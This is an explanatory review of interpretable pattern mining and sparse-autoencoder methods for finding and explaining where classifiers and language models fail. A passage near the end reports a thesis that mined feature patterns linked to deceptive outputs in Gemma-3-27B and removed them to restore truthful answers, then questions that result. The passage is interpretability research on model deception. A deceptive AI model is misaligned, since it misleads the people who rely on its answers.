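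The researchers then took the 50 patterns that saved the most bits and drew five training sentences from OntoNotes for each. Two patterns matched no sentence, which left 240 sentences. Further training on these raised the model's F1 from 0.61 to 0.67, averaged over 20 repetitions, while training on randomly chosen sentences raised it to only 0.62. The difference is much larger than the variation between repetitions, so the patterns help to select useful data.

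Random sentences are a weak baseline, however, because many contain no names or only names that the model already recognizes. The OntoNotes training sentences come with correct labels, so a user could run the model on them and train on 240 that it gets wrong, without mining any patterns. If the pattern-guided sentences did better than those 240, that would show that the patterns themselves help. It would also help to know how much of the gain came from learning OntoNotes's labelling conventions.

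### From wrong answers to differences between texts

*Understanding and Mitigating Classification Errors Through Interpretable Token Patterns* (Hedderich, Klakow and colleagues, 2023) summarizes the same experiments and introduces PyPremise, a Python library that runs Premise in a few lines of code. Premise can compare any two groups of texts, not only those a classifier got right and wrong. Hedderich, Wang and colleagues, again including Fischer, used this in *What's the Difference?* (2025) to study how a language model's output changes with the prompt or the model version. Their approach, Spotlight, generates many texts with each of two prompts or model versions, mines the differences with Premise and gives the patterns to a person to interpret. It uses only AND patterns, without alternatives.

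One prompt asked for a short story about a doctor's day. When the prompt gave no name, 73% of the doctors were women. When it named the doctor Smith, Premise reported the pattern (He, he), and a count showed that 99% of the doctors were men. In another experiment, replacing the line breaks in opinion questions with a double bar raised the share of opinions the model disagreed with from about half to 92%. A user would hardly think to test for these systematic effects.

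Premise also did well when the researchers planted the differences, though not on every test. In formal and informal emails, it had to find phrases of up to ten tokens (words or punctuation marks). It scored an F1 of 0.37 for exact matches, while the three other methods that could handle this much text scored zero. Two of those methods could not find the longer phrases, because one reports only single words and the other was limited to four, as longer patterns took too long. Premise often found most of a phrase, such as "hope, email, finds, well" without "I" and "you". With credit for such fragments, its precision was 0.9 and its recall 0.7.

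Another test changed how often the doctor in a story was a man. Premise missed a shift from 50% to 60% but found larger ones. With 100 stories per group, a ten-point gap would arise by chance about one time in ten, so not reporting it was justified. Several other methods passed, but they only had to list a gendered pronoun, and the test did not penalize irrelevant words. Premise found a shift to 80% with 50 stories per group but not with 10.

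The researchers also asked 50 people to compare groups of ten short texts. Without help, fewer than 60% noticed a difference in gender and only 25% noticed that the crops in farming stories had changed. In the farming task, 54% reported differences that were not there. Showing people the relevant pattern helped, particularly with the crops. But they saw only the correct pattern, which made the task easier than it would be in practice.

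### Newer ways to find weak spots

Researchers now often call a group of inputs with an unusually high error rate an error slice. Much recent work looks for slices that a list of words cannot describe, such as questions that require arithmetic with large numbers, which need not share any particular word. *TIDE* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to read test questions and propose ways of sorting them, for example by topic or by the reasoning they require. The language model is not shown how any model answered. TIDE then uses the tested models' scores to choose among the proposals, preferring splits that make each model's results more uniform within a group and the differences between models larger. It repeats this within each group to build a tree.

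Chen and colleagues built their trees on half of the questions and checked them on the other half. On BBH, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, GPT-5.4 scored 73% overall but 33 points lower in the weak groups. The order of the weak groups stayed similar on the new questions. But the method does not always find the largest weakness. For DeepSeek-V3.2 on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, the weak groups it found were 1.4 points below average, while those found by an older method, EvalTree, were 12 points below.

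Some individual findings may rest on few questions. In microeconomics, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 100% and GPT-5.4 scored 83.3%, which would fit a difference of three answers in a group of 18 questions. TIDE's groups are easier to interpret than word patterns but harder to check, because a language model has to judge whether a question belongs under "microeconomic market reasoning", while anyone can verify that it contains "how" and "many".

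Other methods use different evidence to form the groups. *FailureScope* (Saban, 2026) groups tasks by which of 18 models pass or fail them, ignoring the wording. Rank agreement was 0.81 with 50 tasks chosen from these groups, compared with 0.34 with 50 random tasks. *BehaviorBox* (2025) looks for contexts in which one language model predicts a word better than another does, such as "were" in "if you were". In *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models* (2025), a person confirms whether selected examples belong to a slice, and the method learns from the answers. *ProbeLLM* (2026) searches for failures beyond a fixed test set, which Premise cannot do because it analyses only the inputs it is given.

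Explaining why a classifier fails remains the hardest question. In *CB-SLICE*, Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026) criticize slice descriptions written by a separate language model, because they may be unrelated to how the classifier reached its answer. Their method works on concept bottleneck models, which first predict readable concepts, such as a bird's size, and then use only these to choose a class. They can change one predicted concept at a time to measure how much it affects the answer. In one slice, the model misclassified land birds as waterbirds because it wrongly predicted "medium size", and about 94% of medium-sized birds in the dataset were waterbirds.

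This diagnosis is much more specific than a word pattern, but it requires a particular kind of model and a good list of concepts. In the bird experiment, the list already included the background, the bias the method was supposed to discover. Vreeken's group has since begun to look for causes inside ordinary language models by mining combinations of internal features that accompany failures.

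## Mining learned concepts and large language models

ExplaiNN can handle several thousand neurons and links two neighbouring layers at a time, but a large language model has far more neurons, spread over dozens of layers. Greedy search also gets stuck easily, because each merge builds on the earlier ones. Neurons are awkward items to mine, since many respond to several unrelated concepts. If a neuron responds to both cats and cars, we learn little about the image from knowing that it is on. Vreeken's group has therefore replaced greedy search with small neural networks that learn patterns, and now mines learned concepts instead of neurons.

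### Training an autoencoder to find patterns

An autoencoder is a network that learns to reproduce its input after passing it through a hidden layer. Fischer and Vreeken (2021), in *Differentiable Pattern Set Mining*, turned one into a pattern miner called BinaPs. Each hidden unit represents one pattern and has a weight between 0 and 1 for every item. A training step works as follows:

1. For every weight, draw a 1 with a probability equal to the weight, and otherwise a 0. The items that draw a 1 form the unit's current pattern.
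2. Switch a unit on if enough of its items are in the transaction. BinaPs learns this threshold, which is always at least two.
3. Reconstruct the transaction by listing all items of the units that are on.
4. Compare the result with the original, and change the weights and thresholds slightly to reduce the errors.

After training, BinaPs rounds each weight to 0 or 1 and reads the final patterns from the rounded weights.

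| | A | B | C | D | E | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Draw | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Transaction | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Reconstruction | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With a threshold of two, the unit switches on because A and B are present. It wrongly adds C and misses E, so training lowers C's weight and raises E's. If most other transactions with A and B contain C, later steps raise C's weight again.

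Step 4 uses gradient descent, which depends on how a small change in a weight affects the error. A small change usually has no effect on a unit that is either on or off, so BinaPs calculates the gradient as if the unit's output changed by the same amount as its input. It does not penalize a unit for errors that occurred while the unit was off. It also keeps every weight at or above 1/m, where m is the number of items, so that each unit keeps sampling new items at random.

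Most entries in these tables are 0, so an autoencoder could get nearly everything right by outputting only 0s. BinaPs prevents this by weighting the errors. If a share α of the entries are 1, a missed 1 has weight 1 − α and a false 1 has weight α. When 2% of entries are 1, missing an item counts 49 times as much as wrongly adding one.

This weighting can make patterns too broad. Suppose an item is present in a share q of the transactions that switch a unit on. Adding it to the pattern reduces the error by an average of q(1 − α) per transaction and increases it by (1 − q)α, so other things being equal, the total error falls whenever q is greater than α. MDL would also add a penalty for naming the item, but BinaPs does not. In online grocery orders, BinaPs found one pattern with dozens of fruits that customers bought in arbitrary combinations.

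BinaPs is fast and returns few patterns. On genetic data from 2,504 people with 226,623 features, it found 42 patterns in nine minutes, while three other miners ran out of memory or took more than three days. BinaPs had the advantage of running on a graphics processor. On traffic accident data, it returned 78 patterns, compared with 12,261 from Slim, a greedy miner based on MDL. However, in a test with 100 planted patterns, it recovered only about three quarters of them from 1,000 rows and needed a few thousand rows to recover nearly all. A few hundred failed prompts may therefore be too few to explain a language model's errors.

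### Patterns that separate classes

BinaPs finds patterns that describe a whole table, but explaining failures requires patterns that are more common in one group than in another. *Finding Interpretable Class-Specific Patterns through Efficient Neural Search* (Walter, Fischer and Vreeken, 2024) introduces DiffNaps, which adds a classifier to BinaPs. The classifier predicts a transaction's class from the active hidden units. Training reduces both classification and reconstruction errors, which favours patterns that distinguish the classes as well as describe the data. Other penalties keep the patterns short and push the weights towards 0 or 1.

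Walter and colleagues count a pattern as typical of a class if it is more frequent in that class than in any other and if inputs that contain it most likely belong to that class. This definition can exclude useful patterns when failures are rare. Suppose a pattern occurs in 30 of 100 failures and 90 of 900 successes. It is three times as frequent among failures, but only 25% of the inputs that contain it are failures, so it does not count as typical of failure. Mining equal numbers of failures and successes avoids this problem.

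In tests with planted patterns, Premise exceeded the 24-hour limit when there were more than 20,000 features. It scored about 0.5 on the lenient F1, and DiffNaps scored considerably higher. DiffNaps also handled missing items much better. Its score hardly changed when 20% of the items in the planted patterns were missing, because it can learn a lower threshold, while Premise requires every part of a pattern to be present.

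On smaller tables, Premise can still be the better choice. On a dataset with 131 symptoms and 41 diseases, both methods scored 0.84 on a measure of how well their patterns cover and separate the classes, but Premise needed 187 patterns and DiffNaps 838. DiffNaps also returned about 1,000 patterns for just 187 samples of breast cancer tissue. Unlike Premise, it finds only AND patterns. *DiffVersify*, a follow-up from outside the group, argues that trainable miners find too few patterns when there are many features and much noise, and adds a term to the training objective that rewards better coverage.

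Luis Paulus extended the approach to rules in his 2024 master's thesis, and the group presented the resulting method, RuleNaps, at KDD in 2026. According to *Differentiably Discovering Sets of Rules* (2026), one part of the hidden layer finds items that occur together, such as ABCD, and another splits them into a rule, such as AB → CD. RuleNaps handles hundreds of thousands of features. Its case study is about breast cancer, but mining patterns that connect one layer of a network to the next also requires rules with a head and a tail.

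### From neurons to learned concepts

Neurons may respond to several concepts because a network represents more concepts than it has neurons. It could do this by representing each concept as a combination of neurons, and using the same neuron in many combinations. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) tries to recover these concepts. It takes the activations x of one layer, computes a longer list of features f, and reconstructs x from them:

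f = ReLU(Wx + b), x̂ = Vf + c

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. A common way to train an SAE is to minimize ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ. The first term measures reconstruction error, and the second penalizes active features so that only a few are active for each input. In *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*, Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026) used an SAE that rewrites 768 activations of GPT-2 small, an early language model from OpenAI, as 24,576 features.

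An SAE and a miner such as BinaPs are both autoencoders, but the SAE learns the items, for example "stripes" or "orange fur", while the miner learns which items occur together. SAE features suit on/off mining because most are exactly zero for a given input, so each transaction is short. However, there are too many of them for greedy search, since 24,576 features form about 302 million pairs.

For text, an SAE produces a separate list of features for each token, so the user must first decide how to turn a prompt into one transaction. The user can count a feature as on if it is active anywhere in the prompt, which captures every passing mention of a concept, or use only the last few tokens, which focuses on what the model represents just before it answers.

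### Concepts in ResNet-18 and failures of Gemma-3-27B

Two student theses from 2026 combine SAEs with trainable miners. Their results are taken from CISPA news items, which give few details of the experiments. In her master's thesis, Ghada Nait Said trained SAEs on the layers of ResNet-18, an image classifier. Her rule miner, ExplaiNNaPs, finds rules for how concepts in one layer give rise to concepts in the next. She then joined these rules into a map of the whole network, the ConceptConnectome, which shows textures such as stripes combining into object parts and eventually into a tiger.

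As with ExplaiNN, a user would still have to check that each chain holds as a whole. Nait Said also found that the deeper layers have the strongest causal influence. This may be partly because fewer layers remain after them to compensate for a change.

In her bachelor thesis, Teodora Kamova looks for combinations of SAE features linked to failures of Gemma-3-27B, Google's language model with 27 billion parameters. Her method, RegresNaps, extends DiffNaps from classes to numbers, such as the model's loss, −ln p, where p is the probability it gives to the correct answer. A probability of 45% gives a loss of 0.8, and a probability of 1% gives a loss of 4.6. The model may answer wrongly in both cases, and recording only whether answers are right or wrong would hide this difference. RegresNaps predicts a distribution of values instead of a single number, which helps when, for example, losses are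 either very low or very high.

Kamova found interpretable patterns for errors in recalling facts, distraction and deception. She then ablated the patterns and found that many were causal. Removing the deception patterns restored the truthful answer for up to 55% of deceptive outputs. This is the group's most direct evidence that pattern mining can identify the causes of a language model's failures.

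How strong the 55% result is depends on the questions. If they were yes/no questions, a disrupted model that answered at random would be truthful about half the time, so 55% would mean little. For open questions, it would be impressive. The prompts matter too, because if they included an instruction to lie, the patterns might represent that instruction and not deception in general. It would help to ablate the same number of other active features for comparison, and to check whether answers that were already truthful stay truthful.

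Ablating a whole pattern also cannot show that the combination matters. Suppose a pattern contains features A and B.

| Cause of the failure | Remove A | Remove B | Remove both |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B are both needed | Fixed | Fixed | Fixed |
| Either A or B is enough | Remains | Remains | Fixed |
| Only A matters | Fixed | Remains | Fixed |
| Neither matters | Remains | Remains | Remains |

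Removing both features fixes the failure whenever at least one of them matters, so only removing each one separately shows whether the failure depends on both. In September 2026, the group announced a NeurIPS workshop paper by Kamova, Nils Walter and Joscha Cüppers on discovering causal conjunctions in language models. Separate removals would test whether such a conjunction is real. The announcement gives no results.

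*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026), an ICML position paper, distinguishes evidence from associations, interventions and counterfactuals. A mined pattern is an association, and ablating it is an intervention. But according to the paper, an intervention that shows cause and effect does not necessarily predict how the model will behave. For RegresNaps, this means testing the ablations on prompts that were not used in the mining.

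### What sets add to a ranking of single features

A common alternative to mining is to rank SAE features one at a time by how much their activations differ between two groups of texts. Moghadasi and Ghaderi did this for a task in which GPT-2 small has to complete sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" with the right name. GPT-2 failed on 61 of 300 prompts. The top feature was active on the 45 prompts in which someone hands over "the keys", although its automatically generated label was about cryptographic keys. GPT-2 failed on 42 of these prompts, but on only 19 of the other 255.

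Ablating the feature that looked like the cause did not help. GPT-2 got three of the 45 prompts right before the ablation and two after. When Moghadasi and Ghaderi repeated the analysis with other randomly generated prompts, "the keys" still caused trouble every time, but a different feature ranked first in four of the five runs.

Moghadasi and Ghaderi's results suggest that many of the top features carry the same information. They measured how well features predict failure by AUC, the probability that a random failure gets a higher risk score than a random success. The best feature alone reached 0.839, and the best ten together reached 0.837. A ranking lists these as ten separate findings, but a miner that scores whole sets would tend to combine them into one pattern. The user could then ablate the features together, which Moghadasi and Ghaderi left for future work.

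SAE features did not improve the predictions, though. The best 100 reached an AUC of 0.927, compared with 0.929 for the 768 raw activations. Premise could have found the problem from the prompts alone, because the word "keys" separates failures from successes exactly as the top feature does. By Premise's formula, encoding the word separately for the two groups would save about 106 bits, far more than the pattern takes to state. It therefore makes sense to mine the words first and use internal features for failures that share no wording.

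### Other ways to find groups

Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models*, also group SAE features, but they need only a few prompts. They link features in neighbouring layers of Gemma 2 2B if their activations have a correlation above 0.9 across the tokens of a prompt. They then drop features that are active on more than 1% of tokens in general text and treat each remaining connected group as a module. To test the modules, they ablated the one for China and amplified the one for Nigeria, and the model gave Abuja as the capital of China.

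| What the intervention changes | Whole modules | Best single features |
|---|---|---|
| The country | 96% | 83% |
| The fact asked for, such as capital or currency | 93% | 83% |
| Both | 90% | 75% |

The table shows how often the model gave the intended answer to questions about ten countries. Modules worked better than single features, which supports looking for groups of features, but amplifying a module also changes more of the network. Amplifying the same number of individually important features would be a fairer comparison. In a task on transforming verbs, changing the verb succeeded only 48% of the time and changing the transformation 23%. The researchers had to select the relevant modules by hand, while a pattern miner selects its patterns automatically. But their method uses the strength of activations, which on/off mining discards.

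*Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups* (Shafran, Geiger and Geva, 2026) returns to neurons, arranging a layer's activations in a matrix A, with one column per input, and approximating it as A ≈ ZY. Each column of Z is a feature made of a few neurons that are active together, and Y gives the amount of each feature in each input. In tests on Llama 3.1, Gemma 2 and GPT-2, these features worked better than SAE features for steering the models. Related features also shared combinations of neurons. ExplaiNN's original idea of grouping neurons is therefore still a serious alternative to SAEs, particularly if the method keeps the strength of activations.

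*Decoding Interpretable Logic Rules from Neural Networks* (Geng, Xu and colleagues, 2025) presents NeuroLogic, which extracts rules that predict a network's answer. It first finds neurons that are on for nearly all images of a class. It then selects the neurons in the previous layer that contribute most to them, measured by the average of weight times activation. It learns a threshold for each selected neuron instead of counting every activation above zero as on. To interpret the rules, it looks for image regions whose removal makes a condition false, and a person names what those regions show. One rule for ResNet identifies a dog by its nose, legs and ears. Unlike ExplaiNN and its successors, which rely on co-occurrence, NeuroLogic uses the weights to decide which neurons matter.

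### Flaws that patterns inherit

Interpreting a pattern requires knowing what its items mean, and SAE features often represent something simpler than their labels suggest. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, examined features that were much more active on texts with step-by-step reasoning than on other texts. They inserted a few words typical of each feature, such as "wait", into texts without reasoning. Depending on the model, layer and dataset, this activated between 45% and 90% of the features. For each of the remaining features they analysed, a language model could write texts without reasoning that activated the feature, or paraphrase the reasoning so that the feature was no longer active.

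A pattern miner cannot correct errors in feature labels. If it finds that features labeled "reasoning" and "arithmetic" accompany a failure, the real pattern may be that the text contains "wait" and some digits. Labels can also be wrong in less obvious ways. Deng and colleagues found that none of the modules for prompts about Spain had a feature description that mentioned Spain. Anyone interpreting a pattern should read the texts that activate it and check whether it still appears when those texts are paraphrased.

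SAEs can also hide the associations that pattern mining is meant to find. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso found that if an SAE has fewer features than the model has concepts, it mixes correlated concepts. If "doctor" and "hospital" usually occur together, for example, the feature for "doctor" may also contain part of "hospital". Pattern mining may then miss the link between them or find one that the SAE created. Repeating the analysis with a larger SAE would show whether the pattern depends on this mixing.
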